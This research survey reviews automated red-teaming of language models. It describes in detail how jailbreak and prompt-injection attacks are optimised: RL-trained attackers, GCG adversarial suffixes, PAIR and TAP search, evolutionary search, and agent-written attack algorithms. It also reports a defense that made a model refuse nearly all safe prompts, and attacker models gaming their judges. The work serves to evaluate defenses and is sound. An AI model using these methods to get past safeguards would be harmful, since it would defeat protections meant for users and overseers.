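| Benign prompt, harmless answer | $+h$ | $+r$ | $h+r$ |
| Benign prompt, refusal | $+h$ | $-r$ | $h-r$ |

A defender that always behaves correctly earns $h+r$ on every prompt. One that always refuses loses $2r$ on each benign prompt. With $r=0.5$ and half the prompts benign, it loses an average of 0.5 per message, as before. The game value is no longer zero under these rewards. If perfect behaviour is possible, the game value to the defender is $h+r$, and shortfalls are measured from that baseline.

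But perfect behaviour may not be possible. Liu and colleagues argue that their safety theorem still holds when the defender must not refuse benign requests. The published proof, however, relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule excludes. If every prompt is clearly harmful or clearly benign, the proof is easy to repair by using a defender that refuses only the harmful ones. The repair is harder if the same question about lethal doses could come from a nurse or a poisoner. A defender that sees only the text cannot help one and refuse the other, so the lowest failure rate that a useful defender can achieve may be above zero. In that case, better training could not eliminate all of the measured attack success without making the model less useful.

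Researchers also disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that it should not, because an attacker rewarded for every loss to the defender can win by making it produce gibberish, which is unhelpful and a poor way to refuse a harmful request but harms nobody. They instead reward their attacker for getting real compliance with harmful requests and refusals of benign ones. This dispute matters less for testing a frozen defender than for training, because the tester needs to define only what counts as a success for the attacker, not how to score the defender.

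Computing the defender's half would require training another defender to see how much better it could do against the same attacker and benign traffic. The result would depend on a judgment about how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and it would be of little use for estimating how well a determined attacker would do against the model under test. Most studies therefore report only the attacker's half, along with a separate measure of over-refusal.

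This second number can change how we judge a defense. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LLM-LAT, a method that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers. But on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, it reduced the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5 7B answered from 94.8% to 55.2%. Self-RedTeam kept both models at around 95% or above, though it left more harmful answers. A ranking by attack success rate alone would put the LLM-LAT version of Llama close to the top, even though it refused nearly all the safe prompts.

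### Exploitability within a population

Ma and colleagues report a figure that covers both halves. Their method maintains two populations of language models, a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders.

1. Each red model talks to each blue model for three rounds, and a toxicity model scores the answers. The average scores form a table, with a row for each red model and a column for each blue one.
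2. A solver uses the table to assign each team a mixture, which is a probability for each of its models.
3. A new red model trains against blue models drawn from the blue mixture, whose weights stay frozen. A new blue model trains against the red team in the same way.
4. Both new models join their populations, and the process repeats.

The researchers calculate exploitability by holding one team's mixture fixed and measuring how much the other team could gain by choosing a different mixture of its existing models. They do this for both teams and add the gains. The sum fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations.

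These figures are in units of the toxicity score, which has no fixed scale, so 0.8 does not mean 80%. The scale depends partly on how much data the toxicity model was trained on. When Ma and colleagues trained one on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, it produced much larger rewards. Exploitability figures from different toxicity models therefore can't be compared.

A more basic limitation is that each team can switch only to models already in its population. Two rock-paper-scissors players who have learned only rock and paper will both settle on always playing paper, since it never loses to either. Neither can gain by switching to rock, so NashConv within this population is zero. But a newcomer who plays scissors would beat either of them every round, so NashConv is 2 when all three options are available.

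The same applies to language models. For any given pair of mixtures, exploitability within the population can't exceed true exploitability and may be far lower. An exact solution of the table in step 2 would be a Nash equilibrium of that table, so its exploitability within the population would always be zero, however weak the models were. Ma and colleagues also describe a version of NashConv that measures gains relative to a best-response procedure, which in their system is reinforcement learning, but in their implementation notes they calculate exploitability from the table. The new red model in step 3 comes closer to a real test of the blue team, since it can learn attacks that no existing red model uses. Its gain over the current red mixture, measured before it joins the population, estimates what the table leaves out.

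A defender can have low exploitability within a population and still fail often. By the end of training, the red team succeeded in about 10% of attempts in the later rounds of conversation. If scoring counts only harm, a defender could avoid every failure by always refusing, so the blue team's exploitability on those conversations is at least 10%, even if no existing red model could do better.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of opponents matters. They trained a blue model against a single fixed red model, and the blue model beat it easily, with an average toxicity of −9.65, where anything below zero counts as safe. Against a red model from the population, which the blue model had not trained against, its average toxicity was +7.43.

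## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Finding a best response to a frozen defender is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as it was in poker and Go. Here the attacker's moves are text, so another language model is the natural choice of attacker. Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced this setup in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. Most recent attackers of this type are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

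### One round of training

The details vary between studies, but a round usually goes as follows.

1. The researchers start with a small open-weight model that already follows instructions. They usually leave its original weights alone and train a LoRA adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights.
2. They give this attacker a prompt that contains the request, a description of the task and often a few examples of attacks.
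3. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, typically 8 or 16. They differ because the model draws its tokens at random.
4. The frozen defender answers each attack.
5. The judge gives each answer a reward, usually between 0 and 1.
6. The algorithm makes the attacks with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Then it moves on to another request.

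After training, the researchers freeze the attacker too and count its successes on new attempts. For example, *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on defending against prompt injection, trains a separate 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples for each defense it tests. Each frozen attacker then gets ten attempts at each test case.

Some attackers can also improve within a single session on one request. In Nasr and colleagues' design, the model proposes an attack, receives a score and proposes another, while GRPO updates its weights. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) give their jailbreak attacker up to five rounds per request. From the second round on, it receives its earlier attempts with the defender's replies and scores. The session's reward is the highest score in any round, so a worse later attempt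 doesn't lower it. This suits a worst-case test, where one success is enough.

### The GRPO update

Suppose the attacker writes $G$ attacks on one request and they earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Say eight attacks earn 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about −0.67 for each of the five failures, 0 for the sixth attack, 1.33 for the seventh and 2 for the eighth. The sixth attack did get something out of the defender, but only as much as the average, so the update does not favour it.

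The advantage applies to every token in the attack, since nobody knows which words made the difference. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current attacker divided by its probability under the attacker that wrote the attack. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1\Big).$$

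The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. For the best attack in the example, the first term grows with $\rho$ until it reaches $1.2\times2=2.4$, so raising a token's probability by more than 20% before the algorithm collects new attacks doesn't increase the term further. Similarly, the algorithm stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed attack once it has fallen by 20%. This limits how much one lucky group can change the attacker.

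The second term penalizes the attacker for drifting from the starting model. Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the current attacker and the starting model. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the attacks closer to ordinary language.

Only differences within a group affect the advantages. If all eight rewards in the example were ten times smaller, the advantages would be almost the same. The attacker can therefore learn from very faint signs of progress, but just as easily from random noise in the judge's scores.

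### When every attack fails

If every attack in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the defender's answers. Suppose the judge gives only 0 or 1 and each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

With 16 attacks per group, about 81% of groups are informative when $p$ is 10%, but only 1.6% are when $p$ is 0.1%. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which trains prompt-injection attackers, describes this as a cold-start problem in which essentially every attack in every group gets zero reward against a robust frontier model, and existing methods can't train an effective attacker.

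A success rate near zero at the end of such a run is weak evidence of a strong defender, because the attacker may never have started learning. Timbers and colleagues had similar trouble in Go, where their attacker did badly against AlphaZero until it could practise on weaker settings of the same program. A tester should check whether the reward rose during training before interpreting the final result.

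The simplest remedy is a graded reward. In the worked example, a judge that counted only scores above 0.9 as successes would have given all eight attacks zero. Shah and colleagues use a judge that assigns probabilities to five levels of compliance and averages them into a score between 0 and 1. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, have a language model rate the defender's answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward is

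$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

An answer on a different subject gets no reward, however harmful it is. An answer with $a=10$, $c=0$ and $d=10$ would get 0.5, half the maximum, even though the judge considers it harmless. Such an answer may be a useful step in training the attacker, but it is not a successful attack. The researchers use a separate classifier to count successes at the end.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward the attacker for the quality of its own prompt, including whether it stays faithful to the request. This gives the attacker something to learn from even when the defender refuses everything. But the prompt reward could dominate the total, for example if prompt scores range from 0 to 1 and attack scores only from 0 to 0.1. To prevent this, they standardize each kind of reward separately within the group before adding them, and give the prompt reward half the weight of the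 attack reward.

Another remedy is to give the attacker example attacks to start from. For prompt injections, Shah and colleagues wrote 16 examples by hand and show the attacker four of them each time. On later visits to the same training case, the attacker also sees its best attack so far. The researchers wrote their own examples after having difficulty reproducing the strings of gibberish that *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives its attacker. The handwritten examples alone had success rates of 82–88% on the same defenders, so this attacker started with a lot of human help. For jailbreaks, attacks that score at least 0.5 during training join the pool of examples and become available for other requests.

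*Learning to Inject* also compares each new attack with the best one so far and adds the result to the reward. Shah and colleagues implemented this comparison and then set its weight to zero. They found that the success signal was frequent enough by about step 200, and that early in training the comparison pushed the attacker to produce different attacks rather than effective ones.

*PISmith* (2026), an attacker for testing prompt-injection defenses that the SecOPD researchers later used, adjusts the weight that advantages receive in the training update and adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. The bonus keeps the attacker trying different wordings when successes are rare. According to *Climbing the Hill*, PISmith still fails to train against the most robust models. Varied attacks help training only if they don't all earn the same reward.

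*Climbing the Hill* proposes a curriculum instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use one. Their attacker first learns to attack with a single message, then trains on conversations of up to three turns. Each turn gets its own reward, so the attacker can learn which message drew out the harmful answer.

The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which their attackers succeeded against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The untrained attackers had the same instructions as the trained ones, so the difference between them shows how much training adds.

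| Attacker | Messages per attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The last attacker started near zero partly because of its own safety training. Aligned reasoning models often identified the task as adversarial and censored their responses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded reasoning that stayed committed to the attack. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed succeeded on only about 14% of the requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model modified in a similar way reached 55.0% in conversation, less than the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B.

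### Collapse onto one kind of attack

GRPO rewards the attacker for any attack that works, and once one approach works reliably, it gives no extra reward for finding another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their single-message attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel, changing only the phrasing.

They tried an entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's. It applies to the first five tokens of the attack, where the attacker tends to commit to a strategy, and only when entropy falls below a set level. Its strength depends on the average reward $\bar r$:

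$$\beta_{\text{ent}}=0.01+(\beta_{\max}-0.01)\,\frac{0.8-\bar r}{0.8}\quad\text{if }\bar r<0.8,$$

and 0.01 otherwise. With $\beta_{\max}=0.1$, the bonus has a strength of 0.1 when every attack fails and 0.055 when the average reward is 0.4. With $\beta_{\max}=0.15$, the bonus overwhelmed the reward and the attacks became incoherent. A second method, OPEFO, has no bonus and instead rescales the parts of the update that raise or lower entropy so that they balance.

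| Training | Success rate | Overlap in wording | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| With entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| With OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With the entropy bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but every attack still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. The bonus also lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. Both methods act on the choice of individual tokens, so they can change an attack's wording without changing the idea behind it.

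An attacker that always uses the same approach is at no disadvantage against a frozen defender if that approach is the best one for every request. But its behaviour doesn't show whether it has found the best approach or only the first good one. Collapsing to one approach also makes repeated attempts less useful. If the defender has learned to recognize novels as a disguise, eight attacks about eight different novels may all fail.

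A more direct remedy is a novelty bonus, a reward for attacks that differ in meaning from earlier ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used such a bonus and, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, obtained attacks that were both effective and diverse. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding one to their own system but have not tested it. Shah and colleagues use a much cruder version, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward when a failed attack copies one of the examples word for word.

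### Rewards for the wrong thing

Besides the judge's mistakes, an attacker can learn to exploit any other gap between the score and real success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found one in multi-turn conversations, where their attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to do so. They set the prompt reward to zero whenever the attacker's message contained signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

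In Shah and colleagues' setup, a prompt-injection attacker succeeds if the defender's reply begins with the word "Hacked!". The easiest way to score might be to make the defender output only that word. To discourage this shortcut, Shah and colleagues added a second reward, a tenth the size of the main one, for replies that also complete the user's original task.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one judge to train the attacker and another to produce the reported results. The defender is a language model steered to bring up a certain concept, such as electrical circuits. The attacker writes a 64-token addition to the user's message that should make the concept disappear from the reply. If $c$ is the strength of the concept in the reply, on a scale from 0 to 2, the reward is $(2-c)/2$. An attacker could otherwise earn the full reward by making the defender produce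 nonsense, so the reward is zero if the reply is empty, is a bare refusal or falls below a minimum level of fluency.

Querying a large commercial model for every reward would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller judge on about 60,000 of the larger model's ratings. On 800 new replies, the rank correlation between the two judges' concept ratings was 0.875. All the reported results come from the larger judge, so an attacker that had only learned to exploit the smaller judge's mistakes would gain little. An attacker could still benefit from mistakes that both judges make, and there are probably many of these because the smaller judge was trained to imitate the larger one.

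### A new attacker for every defender

Castillo and colleagues trained 800 attackers for 40 steps each, one for each of 50 concepts under each of 16 combinations of model and steering method. They counted a concept as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5. When a written instruction steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attackers broke 37 of the 39 concepts that had been clearly present. They broke 2 of 37 on Mancelle-3B, the researchers' own model, which receives its steering through a separate channel that the user's text cannot overwrite.

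Both figures depend on first excluding concepts that were barely present. One of the weakest steering methods lost none of its concepts, but it had installed only 5 of the 50. The small number for Mancelle-3B reflects only 40 steps of training with text attacks. Reinforcement learning lowered its average concept score from 1.38 to 1.33, whereas an attack that used gradients to optimize the model's numerical inputs directly lowered it to 1.06. Those inputs need not correspond to any real text, so the gradient attack can try inputs that a text attack can't, but the comparison shows that the model had weaknesses the text attacks did not find.

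Shah and colleagues tested two defenses on five reasoning models. Both train a model to treat a disguised prompt as it would treat the plain one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model's written output, while activation consistency training (ACT) matches its internal activations just before it starts to answer. For prompt injections, the researchers trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts per attacker, and then gave each attacker eight attempts on each of 108 new cases.

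The trained attackers found weaknesses that fixed attacks had missed. On Qwen3-8B with BCT, the fixed attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded on 94.4% of cases. The trained attacker had eight attempts per case, which explains part of the difference. But eight independent attempts with an average success rate of 2.5% would succeed on at most about 18% of cases, so most of the difference must come from better attacks. On the same model with ACT, the corresponding rates were 0.7% and 59.3%.

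On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks from the same benchmark, which succeeded on 27.6% of attempts against BCT and 39.3% against ACT. Trained attackers reversed the ranking, succeeding in 57.4% of cases against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. But the trained attacker had eight attempts at each case, and its 37.0% against ACT is still no higher than the fixed attacks' average for a single attempt. This attacker can't have been close to a best response, so ACT's lead on this model is less certain than it appears. A tester can guard against a weak trained attacker with little extra effort by also running the fixed attacks and keeping whichever result is worse for the defender.

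For jailbreaks, the researchers used a larger attacker, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on just 15 requests because training on all 100 had given poorer results. They then tested it on those 15 and on the 85 it had not seen, with up to 40 attempts per request. The figures are the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Defender | ACT, seen | ACT, unseen | BCT, seen | BCT, unseen |
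|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 14% | 60% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 0% | 67% | 6% |

In five of the ten comparisons, the attacker did better on unseen requests than on those it had trained on. One would expect the opposite, and Shah and colleagues say that readers should treat the results on seen requests as upper bounds for this attacker. With 15 requests, a single success changes the result by almost seven percentage points, so several of these differences may be due to chance. The difference for Phi-4-reasoning with BCT is too large to be explained that way. An evaluation on unseen requests alone would have put this defender's failure rate at 6%, although the same attacker succeeded on two thirds of the requests it had trained on.

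### How much one training run can mislead

Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so two attackers trained in similar ways can have quite different success rates. One example is the attacker in *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model that replaces a few words of a harmful prompt. Its training algorithm is simpler than GRPO because it multiplies each attack's reward by the gradient of the attack's log-probability, without comparing the reward with others in a group. To save money, the attacker trains against Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects unsafe text, before attacking the actual target.

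The researchers tried 99 combinations of training settings and scored each on a development set of 50 prompts. The share of answers the judge considered safe ranged from 64% to 80%, and no setting was consistently better than the others. They then looked at six combinations more closely. Four of the saved attackers had the same development score, 68%, but on the evaluation set the share of safe answers ranged from 2% to 22%, meaning that the attacks succeeded between 78% and 98% of the time.

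A small development set is part of the explanation. With 50 independent prompts and a true rate of 68%, the standard error is about 6.6 percentage points, nearly twice the 3.5-point standard deviation across all 99 combinations. Picking the attacker with the best development score may therefore have been little better than picking at random.

These attackers differed in their settings, so the result doesn't show how much runs would vary if only the random seed changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues give some evidence on seed variation from experiments that trained attacker and defender together. They ran each version of their method with three seeds and tested the defenders on a static attack set. The full method gave an average attack success rate of 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Without the attacker's curriculum, the average was 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

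Published confidence intervals usually don't include this variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, Shah and colleagues give 95% intervals of 28.5–46.4% for ACT and 48.0–66.3% for BCT, which do not overlap. But these intervals reflect only the limited number of test cases, with one particular attacker for each defense. If another training run could change the success rate by 20 points, as different settings did in *RL-ATTACK*, the two defenses could switch order.

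Training several attackers against each defender would help. The strongest attacker matters more than the average, because the aim is to estimate the most a defender can be exploited. The tester should pick the strongest attacker using one set of attempts and measure it on another, since the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. Each defender should also face the same number of attackers, because one that faces more will tend to look worse.

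## Gradient search and search driven by a language model

Reinforcement learning changes an attacker model's weights so that the model writes better attacks. A tester can instead leave every model unchanged and optimize the text of the attack, usually for one request at a time. Gradient search uses the defender's gradients to decide which tokens to change. Alternatively, an ordinary language model can rewrite the attack after each failure.

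### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

The search needs a number to minimize. GCG uses a target reply, which is an opening sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. If the target's tokens are $t_1,\dots,t_H$ and the suffix is $s$, the loss on request $x$ is

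$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid x,s,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is 0 if the defender is certain to begin its response with the target, and about 0.5 if it does so 60% of the time. Attackers hope that a model that has begun to comply will continue. The target restates the request because an attack aimed only at an agreeable first word could succeed by changing the subject.

Each step of the search works as follows.

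1. The program represents each suffix token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these lists, which gives a number $g_{i,v}$ for every position $i$ and every token $v$. Replacing the current token $s_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,v}-g_{i,s_i}$.
2. For each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest estimates. A suffix of 20 tokens therefore has 5,120 candidate changes.
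3. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the defender on each to get the true loss.
4. It adopts the change with the lowest true loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so one 20-token suffix took 256,000 evaluations.

The details of the search greatly affect how often it succeeds. An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same loss and the same number of evaluations per step, AutoPrompt made Llama 2 7B produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG.

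### Why the gradient is a poor guide

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, such as making a pixel slightly brighter in an attack on an image. A token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another, so the estimate in step 1 may be badly wrong. GCG therefore has to check hundreds of candidates by running the defender. Nasr and colleagues also point out that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable, and used GCG on only one of the 12 defenses they tested.

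A result from Zou and colleagues suggests that GCG often stops far from the best attack. When they ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 56% of them. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones. The separate searches could have found that suffix too, so many of them probably failed even though a working attack existed.

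GCG needs the defender's weights, so using it to test a closed model means transferring suffixes from open ones. The defender's behaviour then doesn't guide the search. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the optimization and got worse during the second, as the suffix became too specialized. Their suffixes succeeded on only 2.1% of requests against Claude 2, a commercial model of the time. Starting with a simple word game raised the success rate, so the low figure partly reflected the limits of transfer.

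Testing with GCG can also make a defender look safe if the defender has a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter easily catches the gibberish that GCG tends to produce but may not stop a readable attack.

### Better objectives than the target reply

The target-reply loss can fall almost to zero without the model producing anything harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, in which GCG found a suffix that made the model start with the target more than 60% of the time but finish its answer harmlessly. So even a search that minimizes this loss perfectly can fail to find a working attack. The target is also usually the same for every defender, including those that would never phrase a harmful answer that way.

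Geisler and colleagues replace the loss with the expected harmfulness of the defender's reply. At each step, their version of GCG does the following.

1. It collects up to four replies: one drawn at random, the defender's most probable reply, a seed such as the old target, and the most probable harmful reply found so far.
2. A judge scores each reply for harmfulness.
3. The weight of each reply is its score minus the average score of the others.
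4. The search looks for token changes that make replies with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

This resembles GRPO, except that the update changes the prompt instead of an attacker's parameters. Geisler and colleagues include a small constant in the average to keep the search moving when every reply is equally harmless. In that case, the constant makes each reply's weight slightly negative, which pushes the search away from its current replies.

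With the new objective, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B. The rate rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful output. A tester who had used only the original loss would have reported that this version was nearly invulnerable. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the search now scores each candidate on several replies.

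*TAO-Attack* (2026) keeps the target but adds a second stage. If the defender begins with something close to the target $t$ and then continues harmlessly with text $c$, the loss becomes

$$-\log p(t)+\beta\log p(c),$$

where $\beta$ is positive. Minimizing this keeps the agreeable opening while making the harmless continuation less likely. The attacker doesn't need to know what a harmful continuation would look like.

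Other methods drop the target text. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) argues that a fixed string restricts the search to a narrow set of harmful replies, and reports high success on five open-weight models within 100 steps. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tests an objective based on entropy. Harmful replies found with this objective usually sounded more like the model's normal answers, while the target-reply loss led the model to recite the target word for word. But on Llama 3.1 8B, replies at the end of the search tended to be more harmful with the target-reply loss.

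Scoring the whole reply also makes gradients unnecessary. *ECHO* (2026) searches using only the defender's text and a harmfulness score from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 29,744 replies to imitate three larger judges. This would work on a closed model, though any systematic errors in the small judge's scores become part of the search objective.

### Iterative refinement

A language model can also propose changes to the prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of this method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR).

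1. An attacker model receives the request and instructions to use logical argument, an appeal to authority or role play. It writes an attack.
2. The defender answers without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. If it failed, the attacker model reads the answer and the verdict, comments on what to improve, and writes another attack.

PAIR's attacker model keeps the same weights, so it learns only from the text of the current conversation. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well, and they ran 30 with at most three attempts each. PAIR therefore needs only the defender's text and at most 90 queries per request, compared with GCG's 256,000 evaluations.

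PAIR stops when the judge reports a success, so a false alarm ends the search with an attack that doesn't work. A missed success usually only adds queries. For this reason, Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. On 100 examples labelled by experts, it wrongly counted 7% of failures as successes and missed 47% of real successes. GPT-4 missed only 7% of real successes but wrongly counted 16% of failures as successes.

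PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, a lightly protected open model, but on 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. These are old models, and the low figures reflect the attacker's limits as much as the defenders' strength. The attacker model can use the reasons given in a refusal to decide what to change, but it gets almost no useful information from a defender that always refuses in the same words.

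### Tree search with pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which explores several options at once and keeps only the best at each stage.

1. The attacker model writes four variations of each current attack.
2. A second model discards any that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
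3. The defender answers the rest, and the second model rates the results from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the ten highest-rated attacks go through to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

This allows at most 340 queries, with 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variation at a time, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times. Without the check in step 2, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. They suggest that off-topic attacks could fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

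TAP did much worse on Llama 2 7B, where it succeeded on 4% of requests. Mehrotra and colleagues report a 54% success rate for GCG on the same model, a figure they took from Chao and colleagues. A tester who used only TAP would have judged this model nearly safe and missed its weakness to text that a language model would be unlikely to write.

But GCG's result varies with the setup. Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of only 2% for GCG on Llama 2 7B, using a different set of requests and Llama Guard as the judge. Even if the judge missed half of the successes, the true rate would be about 4%, so most of the difference must come from the requests or other details of the setup.

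### Evolutionary search

PAIR and TAP build on recent attempts in one conversation or branch. An evolutionary search keeps a larger collection of past attacks and repeatedly produces new ones from them. Nasr and colleagues built their evolutionary search on OpenEvolve, an open-source program for improving text or code with a language model.

- The controller stores past attacks and chooses which ones to develop. It sorts them into cells by length and diversity and keeps only the best attack in each cell. This stops one successful style from taking over the collection. It also maintains several separate populations.
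- The mutator is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives a selection of good and random past attacks with their scores and the defender's responses, and writes eight new ones.
- The scorer runs each new attack on the defender. A critic model turns the result into a score from 1 to 10, and the mutator also sees the defender's output as text.

The scorer was probably the hardest part to design. As in reinforcement learning, a score that records only success or failure gives too little guidance, so the search would be little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues also found log-probabilities unhelpful.

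*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about probabilities. In its method, language models rewrite the attack using GCG's target-reply loss as feedback. Averaged over 50 tasks, successful attempts began and ended with lower losses than failed ones, so the loss was useful for ranking attacks even when it remained high. The conclusions may differ because Nasr and colleagues mostly used their search for prompt injections against tool-using assistants, where the probability of an opening phrase may be a poor predictor of the assistant's eventual actions.

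The choice of evolutionary algorithm seems to matter less than the feedback. Nasr and colleagues tried a simpler version with a single collection, and the more elaborate version did better in only a few settings. Against filters, they gave the mutator the filter's confidence score as well as its decision, though a real attacker might not see the score. But the search can underestimate a defender's weakness if the mutator isn't told how the defense works. One defense runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task, and the search became more successful once the mutator had a description of the defense.

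### Agents that write the attack algorithm

In PAIR, TAP and evolutionary search, people design the procedure and a language model writes the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gives the design work to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The agent reads the code and results of 33 existing attack methods and writes a new variant of GCG or of a related method. It tests the variant under a fixed compute budget, uses the result to plan the next version, and repeats this process about 100 times. People then test the finished algorithms on targets the agent has not seen.

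The first defender was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it skip its reasoning and call a harmful message safe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the agent's best algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%. The agent's figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the version with the highest success rate on the test requests. They also measure only whether the attack gets past the classifier, not whether a model behind it would give a harmful answer.

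In the second experiment, the agent improved its algorithms on the artificial task of making three small models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms, without further development, for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after its settings were automatically tuned. An evaluation with the older methods would have overstated the model's robustness even with the same amount of compute.

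Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas. The algorithm that reached 100% merged two earlier variants, and the agent had tried 46 settings for it. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its lowest loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape dead ends, such as changing some tokens at random when the loss stops falling.

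*Claudini* argues that any new defense should have to withstand this kind of automated research. That would raise the standard for gradient attacks, but the resulting algorithms still need the defender's weights and minimize the probability-based loss for a fixed target. So they could miss the same weaknesses that GCG misses in a defender that starts to comply and then gives a harmless answer.

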